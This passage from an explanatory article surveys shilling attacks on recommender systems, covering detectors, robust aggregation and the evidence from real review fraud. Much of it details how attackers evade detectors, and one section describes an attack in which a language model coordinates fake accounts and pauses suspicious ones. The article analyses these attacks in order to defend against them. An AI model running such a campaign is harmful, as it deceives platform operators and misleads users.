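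An invented example shows the effect on the loadings. Take 100 genuine users and 5 fakes, and give everyone a variance of 1. Let each pair of genuine users have a covariance of 0.20 and each pair that includes a fake have a covariance of 0.05, roughly the same ratio as the shared films. If a genuine user's loading is 1, λ is about 20.9, and the equation for a fake user becomes:

*20.9 × loading = (100 × 0.05) + loading + (4 × 0.05 × loading)*

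The solution is about 0.25, so each fake has a quarter of a genuine user's loading. The genuine users in this example share a single taste, whereas real audiences share several, such as a liking for horror or for children's films. These tastes account for the next components, where the fakes again have little weight because their filler is random.

The last step treats each user's loadings on the first two or three components as coordinates and flags the users closest to the origin, where all the loadings are zero, as suspects. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) retests the method against an average attack in which fake profiles equalled 5% of the user base and took their filler from the most popular 60% of films. The detection rate was 100% on MovieLens 100K and on a subset of Netflix ratings, and 96% on a larger MovieLens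 dataset.

These rates don't show how many genuine users are removed by mistake. The method ranks users by suspicion but has no natural cutoff, so someone must decide in advance how many to remove. Shams and Leith always removed 10%. The table shows the best case for this rule on MovieLens 100K, in which the method would rank every fake ahead of every genuine user.

| Fake profiles added to 943 genuine users | Profiles removed | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision |
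|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | – | 0% |
| 9 | 95 | 100% | 9% |
| 47 | 99 | 100% | 47% |
| 189 | 113 | 60% | 100% |

The experimenters knew the size of the attack because they had created it. An operator would have to guess, and would discard genuine users if the guess was too high or leave fake profiles in place if it was too low.

Later methods were designed to avoid guessing the attack's size. One that Sundar and colleagues describe starts with the labels from principal component analysis and measures how hard it is to separate the two groups. If the separation is poor, the method treats this as a sign that many genuine users were mislabelled and switches labels to improve the separation. Another method divides all users into two clusters by features such as RDMA and profile length, then labels the smaller cluster as the attack. There is always a smaller cluster, so this method flags some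 users even when all of them are genuine.

*Shilling Attack Detection* also looks for a cluster of profiles, concentrating on their filler ratings. These methods assume that one operation produced many profiles in the same way, and that these profiles are a minority. The principal component method also assumes that the filler does not follow genuine viewing habits, but an attacker can remove much of this difference by choosing popular films as filler. *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (2009) challenged the assumption that fake profiles must be highly correlated. Beyond recommenders, researchers have used related spectral methods to look for poison in the training data of neural networks.

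### Items whose ratings suddenly change

An attacker can vary the filler in many ways but still has to rate the target item, so some detectors look for the target first and examine user profiles afterwards, if at all. This can also save work on a site with far more users than items.

Williams borrowed one such method from factories, where engineers use control charts to notice when a machine starts producing faulty parts. The chart has an upper and a lower limit, and a measurement outside them calls for investigation. For a recommender, the measurement is a film's average rating, and the limits come from similar films that the operator believes to be clean. When films have at least 25 ratings, the limits are approximately:

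*limits = average rating of similar films ± 3 × typical spread ÷ √(number of ratings − 0.5)*

The spread is the standard deviation of a film's ratings. Williams grouped films by their number of ratings and their average, because a rating that is normal for one group could be strange for another. The table uses his averages for three of the groups and assumes a spread of one point. It shows what would happen if 28 fake users, about 3% of the user base, gave a typical film in each group a 5.

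| Group | Ratings per film | Average before attack | Upper limit | Average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few ratings, low average | 31 | 2.61 | 3.15 | 3.74 |
| Medium number, high average | 98 | 3.54 | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| Many ratings, high average | 246 | 3.82 | 4.01 | 3.94 |

The first film is far above its limit, the second only just crosses it, and the third stays within it. The experiments followed this pattern. At an attack size of 3%, the charts caught every push attack on films with few ratings, or with a medium number of ratings and a low average. They missed many small attacks on films in the other two groups. Those misses matter less because the many genuine ratings that hide an attack also limit how far it can shift the film's rating.

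The precision of these charts would be lower in practice. Williams tested each film once without an attack and once with one, so half the cases were attacks. In a catalogue of 1,682 films with one target, even a 1% false positive rate would produce about 17 false alarms for the one real attack.

### Bursts of ratings

A control chart pools all of a film's ratings, but their timing is also evidence. Someone who enters 100 ratings in a minute is almost certainly using a program, and a film that suddenly receives many identical high ratings may be the target of a push.

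To test this, Williams divided seven months of MovieLens ratings into 72 intervals of three days. He treated the first 20 intervals, about two months, as a clean history. He then added fake ratings at random times during the next 20. The detector flagged an interval as a possible push if its average rating was too high compared with the history:

*interval's average > historical average + 1.96 × historical spread ÷ √(number of historical ratings)*

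For a nuke, the method checked for an average that was equally far below. If a film already had high ratings, pushes were hard to detect and nukes were easy. When the method worked, it identified the target, the direction of the attack and the period in which it happened, which an operator could use to narrow the search for fake profiles.

However, its precision was much lower than that of the control charts, probably because the formula uses the number of ratings in the whole history, although a three-day interval may contain only one or two new ones. With 25 historical ratings and a spread of one point, the threshold is 0.39 points above the average. If the film's average is 2.6, a single honest rating of 4 in a quiet interval will trigger a false alarm. Using the number of ratings in the new interval would give more reasonable limits but would miss some small attacks.

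Methods based on timing assume that the attacker adds fake ratings within a short period. Shams and Leith point out that the results also depend on the length of the time interval, and that one such method was evaluated only on items with at least 500 ratings. The obscure and new products that sellers most want to promote have far fewer. Even so, a detector that forces attackers to spread their ratings over months makes a campaign slower and more expensive.

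### Ratings the recommender did not expect

A recommender predicts how each user will rate an item, so a detector can compare those predictions with the actual ratings. One method flags an item when the average gap between them is too large. Shams and Leith found that, with a threshold of 1.5 points, this method caught between 94% and 100% of average attacks across their three datasets, provided the fake users gave the target the highest rating. If the fake users rate the target one step lower, the method often misses the attack.

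Their own method instead measures how new ratings would affect a recommender that uses matrix factorisation. When a block of new ratings arrives, the system calculates how far they would move the list of numbers that represents the item. The shift depends on the gap between the new ratings and the recommender's predictions, the tastes of the new raters, and how much is already known about the item from earlier ratings.

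Suppose each item has only one number and every user's number is 1, so that an item's number is its average rating. If 100 genuine users have given the item an average of 2, ten fake 5s would raise it to 250 ÷ 110, or about 2.27. If only 20 genuine users had rated it, the same ten ratings would raise it to 90 ÷ 30, or 3. With longer lists of numbers, the system measures the item's distance from a chosen group of users before and after the update. If the distance grows by more than a set amount, the system leaves the whole block of ratings out of training, though the accounts can still receive recommendations.

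Against standard average and random attacks on two MovieLens datasets, this method could detect every block of fake ratings while rejecting fewer than 10% of the genuine blocks. It failed when fake profiles made up less than 1% of users. Shams and Leith argue that such weak attacks have little effect on the target anyway. This is sensible because the attacks that a detector misses when it measures harm directly will mostly be those that do little harm. The argument is less convincing for items near the edge of a recommendation list, where a small shift can change what many people see.

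The method also needs 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each group of users before it can judge new ones, and a newly launched product will not have them. Shams and Leith suggest asking professional critics or randomly chosen users for the first ratings. If an attacker supplies those ratings instead, the system will judge honest users against the fake opinion.

### Groups of accounts with a common target

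Evidence about items and evidence about users can reinforce each other. The simplest case is a feature that Williams called target model focus. A program first picks out the most suspicious item or items in every profile, using the tests for known attacks. It then counts how often each item comes up:

*focus on an item = number of times it is a suspected target ÷ total for all items*

Each profile's score is the highest focus among its own suspected targets. One person's enthusiasm for an obscure film means little, but if dozens of profiles have the same obscure film as their most suspicious item, each deserves a closer look. The score's information gain was between 0.174 and 0.194 for the four push attacks, out of a possible 0.276. Williams considered his way of picking suspected targets crude and expected a better one to improve detection.

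UnRAP (unsupervised retrieval of attack profiles) detects fake profiles without a list of known attacks. *Unsupervised Retrieval of Attack Profiles in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Bryan, O'Mahony and Cunningham, 2008) treats shilling as an anomalous structure in the data. It adapts a score that geneticists use to find biclusters, which are sets of genes that behave alike under some conditions but not others. In a recommender, the equivalent is a set of users who behave alike on some of the items.

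Scores of this kind start with the part of a rating that averages cannot explain, called the residue:

*residue = rating − user's average − item's average + overall average*

If a user's ratings average 4 and the overall average is 3.6, we would expect that user to give 3.4 to a film that averages 3. A rating of 5 leaves a residue of 1.6. UnRAP ranks users by how badly their ratings fit the general pattern, looks for a target item that the most anomalous users share, and then uses that item to decide which of the suspects belong to the attack. Bryan and colleagues found it effective against the attacks in the literature, and Sundar and colleagues think it is more likely than a trained classifier to catch new kinds of attack.

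Other methods look for dense blocks, groups of users who have nearly all rated the same group of items. In MovieLens 100K, only 6.3% of the possible user-film pairs have a rating. If 28 segment profiles all rate the target and the same five selected films, every cell in that block of 28 users and six films is full. In random and average attacks, only the target is certain to appear in every profile, so the block is one film wide and looks the same as the ratings of any film that 28 people have rated. Dense-block methods therefore assume that the fake accounts share several items, either because the attack recipe requires it or because the attacker reuses the accounts for several customers.

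The share of filled cells cannot be the only measure of density, because a single rating completely fills a block of one user and one item. A common alternative divides the number of ratings in a block by the number of users plus items. A program can search for the densest block by repeatedly removing the user or item with the fewest remaining ratings and keeping the highest-scoring block it finds. The 28 segment profiles score 168 ÷ 34, or about 4.9, on their six shared films. All of MovieLens 100K scores about 38 because its users are unusually active, so this search would find active real users long before it found the fakes. It is more likely to find fakes on a shopping site where most customers review one or two products.

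Genuine fans also form dense blocks. Williams defined horror fans using only combinations of three films that at least 50 users had rated 4 or 5, and MovieLens 100K contained enough of these combinations for the experiment. A group of accounts that all love *Psycho*, *Alien* and *The Shining* is therefore not suspicious in itself. It is more suspicious if the same accounts also praise a film that few other horror fans have rated, particularly if they did so in the same week. Sundar and colleagues describe a method that combines evidence in a similar way. It groups users by their features to find suspects, identifies items that look suspicious, and then uses those items to check the suspects again.

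## Have the detectors held up against adaptive attackers and real fraud?

Almost all the recall figures so far were measured against attackers who followed a published method and didn't try to hide. An attacker with money at stake would change methods as soon as a detector began removing accounts. Researchers have run many experiments with such adaptive attackers. There is less evidence from platforms with known fraud, and most of it concerns fake likes and reviews rather than fake ratings.

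### Small changes to known attacks

Williams tested three simple disguises on the random and average attacks. Target shifting gives the target a rating one step below the maximum. Noise injection adds a small random amount to every filler rating, so an average-attack profile no longer follows the averages suspiciously closely. User shifting raises or lowers all the filler ratings in a profile, by a different amount for each profile, so the fakes resemble one another less.

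Target shifting made little difference to the DePaul classifier, although it often defeats the prediction-gap detector that Shams and Leith tested. The other two disguises worked much better against the classifier. In a 1% push attack with short profiles, they reduced its recall for the average attack by more than 37%. In nuke attacks, recall fell by over 30% for the average attack and over 50% for the random attack.

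On a recommender with no detector, the noisy and shifted profiles moved predictions nearly as far as the originals did. Williams had expected that departing from the known patterns would weaken the attack.

Filler drawn from popular items is another disguise, and it works directly against Mehta's principal component method, which relies on fake users sharing few films with genuine ones. In the earlier example of 168-film profiles, the number of shared films depends on where the attacker looks for filler:

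| Source of the fake user's filler | Films shared with a typical genuine user |
|---|---|
| All 1,682 films | 17 |
| Most popular 60% | 28 |
| Most popular 20% | 71 |

Two genuine users also share about 71, so the difference disappears at 20%. This may explain why the method still did well in Shams and Leith's retest, which took filler from the top 60%, while *Supervised approach for detecting average over popular items attack* describes existing detectors as performing badly against popular filler.

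In *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, Cheng and Hurley argued that recommenders which cluster users had looked robust only because nobody had designed an attack for them. They designed one using fake profiles with little similarity to one another. It could easily avoid principal component detection and still promote the target item.

At the same conference, Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009), in *Statistical attack detection*, agreed that effective attacks could escape every detector then proposed, but showed that a carefully designed statistical detector could find these too. A hypothesis test of this kind compares two explanations for a profile:

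*likelihood ratio = probability of the profile if it is fake ÷ probability of the profile if it is genuine*

In a simplified, invented example, an attacker picks 100 films at random from the 1,000 most popular, so each has a 10% chance of appearing in a fake profile. Half of genuine users have rated one blockbuster on that list, so a fake profile is 1.8 times as likely as a genuine one to lack it (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Only 1% of genuine users have rated a minor film on the list, so a fake profile is 10 times as likely to include it (0.1 ÷ 0.01). If the films are treated as independent, a profile that lacks five such blockbusters and includes three such minor films has a combined ratio of about 19,000. Even if only one profile in a hundred is fake, the odds are about 190 to 1 that this one is.

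The attacker could respond by choosing each film about as often as genuine users do, which would bring these ratios close to 1. Hurley and colleagues did not settle whether a profile could be statistically identical to a genuine one and still be effective. CopyAttack, which reuses real people's profiles from another service, suggests that the filler can come very close to matching a genuine profile.

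### Attacks with very few accounts

Detectors that compare accounts with one another work best when there are many fakes to compare. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that used between one and 15 fake accounts. They argue that attackers have typically needed fakes equal to at least 1% of a platform's users, which is hard to achieve on a site with millions, but Lam and Riedl raised predictions by a full point with fakes equal to 0.3% of users.

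IndirectAD promotes the target item through a second item, called the trigger, that is easier to recommend to the intended audience. The fake profiles contain both items, so the recommender learns to associate them, and as it recommends the trigger more, it also recommends the target more. Mao and colleagues tested this on Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, Steam games and MovieLens 1M, with three recommenders. They measured the hit ratio, the percentage of targeted users who see the target among their top 20 recommendations.

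Ten fake users (a poisoning rate of 0.1%) raised the hit ratio from zero to 1.14% in a matrix factorisation recommender trained on the book data, and five (0.05%) raised it to 0.38%. An earlier attack had a hit ratio of zero with either number of fake users.

These percentages represent very few people. All the hit ratios for books in this comparison are multiples of 0.0952%, which fits a test group of 1,050 users. If that is the group's size, the ten fakes reached 12 people and the five fakes reached four. On MovieLens 1M, the 0.05% attack used a single fake user, and the hit ratio for the same type of recommender rose from 5.82% to 6.20%. But two runs without any attack differed by more than that, at 5.36% and 5.82%, so the fake user had no clear effect.

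Mao and colleagues measured detectability by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine user. Guessing gives 0.5. They first tried Catch the Black Sheep, a detector that starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads suspicion to connected users and items. Its AUC never exceeded 0.22, so it usually ranked fakes as less suspicious than genuine users. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUC of at least 0.78, but an operator without labelled fakes would not know to reverse it.

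The second detector measures how often the pairs of items in a profile occur together across the whole dataset. IndirectAD leaves this kind of evidence, so the attackers also tried putting the trigger and target together in only some of the fake profiles.

| Fake profiles containing both items | Hit ratio, 0.1% attack | AUC, 0.1% attack | Hit ratio, 0.05% attack | AUC, 0.05% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
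| 100% | 0.74% | 0.72 | 0.19% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.55% | 0.67 | 0.27% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.61% | 0.72 | 0.20% | 0.59 |
| 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 | 0.20% | 0.59 |
| Earlier attack, no trigger | 0.31% | 0.60 | 0.15% | 0.55 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, reducing the overlap from all the profiles to 30% cut the hit ratio by almost half and made the attack about as hard to detect as the earlier one. The trade-off between effectiveness and detectability isn't smooth, though, because the 50% version was weaker than the full attack and no harder to detect. At 0.05%, there are only five fake profiles, so the rows differ by one or two profiles each, and the results varied too much between runs for their order to mean much.

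The earlier attack also did better here than in the main comparison, where it scored zero against the same recommender. At the higher poisoning rate, IndirectAD at full strength was about 2.4 times as effective as the earlier attack, a smaller advantage than in the main comparison.

Even the most detectable version would be hard to act on because false alarms would far outnumber the fakes. The book data has 21,965 genuine users, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 220 false alarms while looking for ten fakes. Mao and colleagues suggest monitoring sudden changes in how often two items occur together, especially when one of them is unpopular. They don't claim the attack would get past a real platform's checks on new accounts, timing and bots.

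### Fakes that are too typical

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generated entire profiles with a diffusion model, a type of system better known for producing images, trained on a quarter of the ratings data. An extra training term pushed the fake profiles apart so that they wouldn't form an obvious cluster. With one fake user for every 100 genuine ones, the attack put unpopular targets into more top-50 lists than five earlier attacks did on all three datasets.

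Disguising the profiles with this variety weakened the attack on Douban, a dataset with few ratings per item, where removing the extra term raised the hit ratio from about 0.3% to 0.36%. It did not weaken the attack on MovieLens 100K, where removing the term lowered the hit ratio from 2.20% to 2.17%.

Qiao and colleagues then measured how far each profile was from the centre of the genuine population, allowing for the normal spread of users. Real users averaged a distance of 1.63, with a variance of 0.345, while the fakes averaged 1.13, with a variance of 0.029. Qiao and colleagues treat the short distance as evidence of stealth, and a detector that looks for outliers would miss these accounts.

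But the distances of real users varied 12 times as much as those of the fakes. A group of accounts that are all equally typical is unusual, much like the average-attack profiles that Williams designed filler variance to catch. A detector built to find such groups might catch these fakes, though this is an inference from the published scores and has not been tested.

### Fake accounts that react to the defence

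In the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, a language model coordinates the fake accounts over 18 rounds and adjusts the campaign to the recommender's response. Some accounts act like ordinary customers while others promote the target, and accounts that start to look suspicious pause for a while. The language model identifies suspicious accounts partly by signs that detectors also use, such as extreme ratings and overlap between accounts.

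With one recommender on MovieLens 100K, this attack put an unpopular target in the top ten for 4.0% of test users, compared with 1.4% for the best earlier attack and 0.2% without an attack. The campaign took only about 24 minutes to get the target into the top ten.

Nguyen and colleagues tested five detectors on five datasets, including the DePaul classifier and the principal component method. The detectors' recall was between 26% and 35% for Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, compared with 57% to 92% for three earlier attacks.

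The other published figures make this drop hard to interpret. The DePaul classifier had 34.5% recall, 36% precision and 38.5% accuracy on MovieLens 100K. Those three numbers are compatible only if about half the accounts in the test were fake and the detector flagged about 58% of the genuine ones. By the same calculation, it flagged about 5% of genuine accounts in the test against PoisonRec, an earlier attack.

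An operator would not keep running a detector at a setting where it flags genuine users more often than fakes. The results suggest that the coordinated attack impaired these detectors, but they don't show what recall to expect at a tolerable false positive rate, particularly on a platform where fakes are 1% of accounts instead of half.

### Reading what the accounts chose

Most of the detectors described so far use items only as identifiers, so a horror film and a cookery book differ only in who rated them and how. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses what the items are about. Its first stage uses only behaviour to flag accounts that closely resemble another account or concentrate on unpopular items. In the second stage, a language model uses the titles and descriptions of the items in each flagged account's history to classify the account as real or fake.

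The tests used MovieLens 1M, a set of news articles and Amazon clothing data. The six attacks ranged from random and bandwagon profiles to profiles generated by machine learning, with fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones. A small language model fine-tuned for the task had an average recall of 99.4% to 100%, depending on the dataset, and false positive rates between 0.07% and 0.51%. A much larger model without this tuning had an average recall of 86% to 93%.

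The biggest gain was in precision. On MovieLens 1M, the fine-tuned system found all 60 fakes with about four false alarms, a precision of 93%. Catch the Black Sheep, the detector that had failed against IndirectAD, found 57 but raised about 96 false alarms, a precision of about 37%.

The training data included the same six attacks, so these results are for known methods. Recall was still between 97% and 100% against two attacks absent from training. However, Li, Zhou and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the language model. Such an attacker could choose filler that makes sense as one person's taste, or copy a real person's history. The test also predates IndirectAD and the coordinated attack, so it included neither.

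The SemanticShield study and the study of the coordinated attack happen to have tested three of the same detectors against the same attack, PoisonRec, on MovieLens 1M. Their results are very different:

| Detector | Recall reported by Li, Zhou and colleagues | Recall reported by Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component method | 0% | 75% |
| GAGE, which clusters users by their links to items | 47% | 62% |
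| A method that combines several user features with signs of collusion | 100% | 60% |

The detectors rank in opposite orders in the two papers. The teams may have used different thresholds, target items or numbers of fakes. Whatever the reason, a recall figure from one paper is weak evidence of how well a detector would do elsewhere, even against the same attack.

### Fraud on real platforms

All the attackers in these experiments were researchers. Seminario observed that nobody had studied attacks on recommenders "in the wild", so the field had relied on laboratory models of malicious users. Those models generate ratings from statistical distributions, and real fraudsters may not rate items that way. Studies of fake likes and purchased reviews give some idea of what real fraud looks like.

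In *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*, Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues (2014) tested principal component analysis on Facebook accounts known to be fake, hacked or colluding. Their method learned the main patterns in ordinary users' likes and flagged accounts whose behaviour did not fit them. It caught over 66% of the misbehaving accounts, with a false positive rate below 0.3%. The accounts it caught were responsible for more than 94% of the misbehaviour.

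This is good evidence that the general approach can work on real fraud. It is weaker evidence for Mehta's detector, which looks for accounts with little weight in the main patterns, while the study looked for accounts that the patterns fail to explain. The study also dealt with likes, which have no rating scale.

Amazon reviews are closer to the recommender setting, but they are hard to label because people cannot reliably recognise a false review by reading it. *Opinion Spam and Analysis* (Jindal and Liu, 2008) examined 5.8 million Amazon reviews and trained a classifier using duplicates and near-duplicates as examples of spam. The reviews came from a real marketplace, but the labels covered only fraudsters who reused their text, so anyone who wrote each fake review afresh would have counted as honest.

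In *Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, He, Hollenbeck, Proserpio and colleagues (2022) had more direct evidence because they observed which sellers were buying reviews through private Facebook groups. These sellers' products were tightly clustered in the network that links products to their reviewers. Features of this network predicted which products sellers had bought reviews for, and a clustering method could identify those products without labels.

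The clusters arise because sellers hire from the same limited pool of reviewers. A seller can easily have a review reworded, but finding reviewers who have never worked for other sellers is much more expensive. This supports the recommender methods that look for groups of accounts with several items in common. It supports methods that look for artificial filler less, since a paid reviewer may be a real customer whose other purchases are genuine.

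### What evasion costs the attacker

A detector can have high recall on known attacks and still give little protection, either because attackers can easily evade it or because the fakes it misses can still do most of the damage. Lam and Riedl's results show the second problem. Against the user-based algorithm, 25 average-attack profiles had about four-fifths of the effect of 100. A detector that removed 75 of the 100 would therefore have 75% recall but reduce the attack's effect by only about a fifth.

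A more useful test measures the damage an attacker can still do after adapting to the defence:

*remaining effect = largest prediction shift that any attack within the attacker's budget achieves with the detector running*

Nobody can try every possible attack, so an experiment gives only a lower limit on this number. It is still more informative than recall alone, because a disguise that evades the detector but weakens the attack counts partly in the detector's favour.

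Williams came close to this test by comparing the largest shifts that the disguised and undisguised attacks achieved across different amounts of filler. The classifier was weakest against short profiles, so he also discounted neighbours who shared few items with the user, as Lam and Riedl's recommender did. With both defences, the largest shift from any attack he tested was 0.06 points, compared with 0.86 against the basic neighbour method.

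The combination works because it forces the attacker to give up either stealth or influence, which the classifier alone did not do. A short profile can escape the classifier but has little influence because it shares few films with genuine users, while a long profile has more influence but gives the classifier more evidence. Williams warned that this might not hold for attacks built around popular items, because even a short profile of bestsellers shares many items with genuine users.

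## Can a recommender resist fake profiles without identifying them?

Williams's rule of discounting neighbours who share few items weakens fake profiles without deciding which ones are fake. Other researchers have built whole recommenders on this principle, called robust aggregation, which is combining many contributions so that a few bad ones can change the result only a little. Such a recommender needs no examples of known attacks, and nobody loses an account because of a false alarm. However, it is vulnerable to attacks that supply a large share of the ratings for one item, and it ignores some honest opinions along with the fake ones.

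### How far a fake rating can move an average

Suppose five readers rate a book 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 2. If the scale had no upper limit, one fake reader could raise the mean to about 168 by entering 1,000, and a larger number would raise it further, but the median would still be 2.

Real rating scales have a limit, so a fake reader can enter at most a 5. The table adds fake 5s to the same five genuine ratings.

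| Fake ratings of 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 5 |

Two fake ratings raise the mean by almost a point but don't change the median. Once fake ratings outnumber genuine ones, however, the median rises to 5, while the genuine ratings keep the mean down to 3.6. The median therefore protects a book with hundreds of ratings well, but gives very little protection to a new one with five.

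M-estimators, a class the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, include compromises between the mean and the median. The mean minimises the total squared gap to the ratings, so a rating three points away pulls three times as hard as a rating one point away. The median minimises the total gap without squaring, so every rating pulls equally hard whatever its distance. In Huber's best-known version, the pull grows with the gap up to a limit and then stays constant. With a limit of one point, a single fake 5 would move the estimate for this book to 2.25, halfway between the median and the mean.

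Recommending is harder than averaging because a recommender must predict different ratings for different people. Robust recommenders therefore apply these ideas inside a model of users' tastes.

### Sorting users into taste groups

Probabilistic latent semantic analysis, a method that Hofmann first developed for text, assumes that a small number of hidden taste groups lie behind the ratings. Each user belongs partly to several groups. Training alternates between two steps: it estimates how strongly each user belongs to each group, then recalculates each group's typical ratings, giving more weight to the users who belong to it most strongly. A simple version predicts ratings as follows:

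*predicted rating = Σ (user's share in the group × group's average rating of the item)*

Suppose Mira belongs 90% to a group that gives Book T a 2 on average and 10% to a group that gives it a 3. Her predicted rating is 2.1. An attacker adds 50 near-identical profiles that rate the book 5. These profiles are so alike that they form their own group. Mira might belong 2% to that group, which lowers her share in her main group to 88%, so her predicted rating rises only to 2.16.

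This fits Williams and colleagues' finding that small segment attacks affected a cluster-based algorithm less than the other algorithms. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009), Yan and Van Roy also interpret earlier experiments as showing that latent semantic analysis is relatively robust. They add that, under certain assumptions about the data, it belongs to a class of algorithms whose average distortion has a mathematical limit.

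The protection depends on the fakes being alike. If ten of them instead imitate Mira's main group, where 20 genuine readers have given Book T an average of 2, the group's average rises to 3 and so does Mira's prediction. Cheng and Hurley's 2009 attack, which used varied profiles, succeeded against recommenders of this kind.

### Matrix factorisation with capped or trimmed errors

Matrix factorisation usually chooses lists of numbers to minimise the total squared gap between predicted and actual ratings, so it shares the mean's weakness. In *Robust collaborative filtering*, Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007) replaced the squared gaps with an M-estimator. They concluded that this did not add significant stability, although their algorithm could make better recommendations than existing ones.

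Two features of the problem may explain the disappointing result, though this is an inference. The first is the rating scale. If the system predicts a 2 for the target and a fake user gives it a 5, a limit of one point cuts that rating's pull from three to one, which the attacker can offset with three times as many fakes. The second is that training also fits a list of numbers to each fake user. Those numbers can adjust until they predict the fake ratings fairly well, leaving errors too small for the limit to matter.

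Cheng and Hurley (2010), in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*, went further and left the worst-fitting ratings out of the calculation altogether:

*error to minimise = sum of the h smallest squared gaps*

The number *h* is how many ratings the system keeps. A program can fit the model, set aside the ratings it predicts worst, refit it to the rest, and repeat until the set of kept ratings stops changing. This suits shilling attacks because the damaging rating, the one for the target, is often the one that fits genuine users' tastes worst. The system can drop that rating without deciding whether the account that entered it is fake.

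For the book with five genuine ratings and two fake 5s, trimming to the five ratings that agree best leaves only the genuine ones, so the estimate is exactly 2. Cheng and Hurley found trimming more robust than ordinary least squares or an M-estimator, and their recommender was more accurate and more robust than earlier robust ones.

Trimming fails under the same condition as the median. With six fake 5s and *h* set to 6, the fakes agree perfectly and the system discards every genuine rating. Like Mehta's principal component detector, trimming also requires a guess about the size of the attack, but if the guess is wrong, honest users lose some of their ratings rather than their whole profiles. An attacker who knows about the trimming could give the target a 4 instead of a 5, a tactic called target shifting. The rating would be more likely to survive but would presumably promote the target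 slightly less.

### Making raters earn their influence

Unlike these methods, the influence limiter, an algorithm Sami and Resnick proposed in 2007, takes into account whether a rater's past opinions turned out to be useful. Their paper *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) compares it to a prediction market, where traders gain or lose depending on whether they moved the price in the right direction.

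The system keeps a separate credit balance for each rater with each recipient of recommendations. When someone rates an item, the system calculates how much the rating would change the recipient's prediction and how much damage that change would do if it proved wrong. It limits the change so that the possible damage does not exceed the rater's credit. If the recipient later rates the item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse and raises or lowers the rater's credit accordingly.

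Each new rater starts with a credit of *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake identities the operator wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage the operator will accept.

Suppose *c* is 1 and *n* is 100, so a new rater starts with 0.01 credit. The system predicts a 0.30 chance that Mira will like Book T, and measures error as the squared gap between that chance and the outcome, which is 1 if she likes the book and 0 if she doesn't. A new rater then praises the book. Raising the chance to 0.90 would increase the error from 0.09 to 0.81 if Mira dislikes it. The rater's credit allows an increase of only 0.01, so the chance rises to about 0.316.

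If Mira dislikes the book, the rater has no credit left. If she likes it, the small change has reduced the error by about 0.022, and the rater's credit grows to 0.032, enough to move a similar prediction from 0.30 to 0.35 next time. A rater who is usually right gains influence at an increasing rate.

The damage each rater does can exceed the good they have done by at most *c*/*n*. If *c*/*n* is 0.01, 100 fakes together can do at most 1 unit of net damage, equivalent to changing one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one. This limit holds whatever share of the raters is honest. A rater who wants as much influence as possible also does best by rating honestly.

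The guarantee holds only if the attacker has no more than *n* identities and the attack meets some mild technical assumptions. It covers only the immediate change in a prediction. A fake rating may also distort how the recommender responds to later ratings, and Resnick and Sami left that kind of damage to future work.

The guarantee's main limitation against a push attack is that it covers only net damage across all items. Fake accounts could build up credit by rating 200 books helpfully, then use it to promote Book T. Recommendations would still have improved overall, but users would see a promoted book. Resnick and Sami chose to limit net damage because a fixed limit on every item would make the recommender ignore more information from good raters.

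The system also holds back genuine newcomers, just as it holds back fakes. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of the order of log(*n*/*c*). The logarithm makes sense because credit grows by a constant factor with each success, so a rater who starts with much less credit needs only a few more successes to catch up. When *c* is 1, preparing for 10,000 fakes instead of 100 doubles this limit.

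They also proved that any recommender with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information of the same order from each genuine rater, because it takes many ratings to tell a well-informed newcomer from somebody guessing at random. So no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

### A limit on average distortion

Yan and Van Roy asked whether some recommenders are robust without tracking how useful each rater is. Their answer covers linear algorithms, a narrower class than the name suggests. Such an algorithm learns a probability for every possible pattern of tastes. If 10% of the profiles are fake, each probability is exactly 90% of the value it would have learned from the genuine profiles alone plus 10% of the value it would have learned from the fakes alone.

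As a user rates more items, the algorithm updates those proportions. Suppose each of Mira's ratings is twice as likely under the genuine patterns as under the fake ones. The odds in favour of the genuine patterns start at 9 to 1, and after five ratings they are 288 to 1. The weight of the fake data falls from 10% to about 0.35%.

From this, Yan and Van Roy derived a limit:

*average distortion ≤ (1 ÷ n) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − r))*

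This time *n* is the number of items the user has rated, and *r* is the share of profiles that are fake. The formula measures distortion by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Halving the divergence and taking the square root gives a limit on the typical (root-mean-square) change in predicted ratings. The table converts that limit to points on a five-point scale.

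| Share of profiles that are fake | User has rated 5 items | 22 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

In Yan and Van Roy's example, a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time. If one profile in ten is fake, the system can keep its accuracy at 75% or better by asking new users to rate 21 products before it recommends anything.

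The limit holds even if the attackers coordinate and know all the genuine data. But it assumes that the user's ratings follow the patterns the algorithm would have learned from genuine profiles, so it protects users less when the algorithm models their tastes badly.

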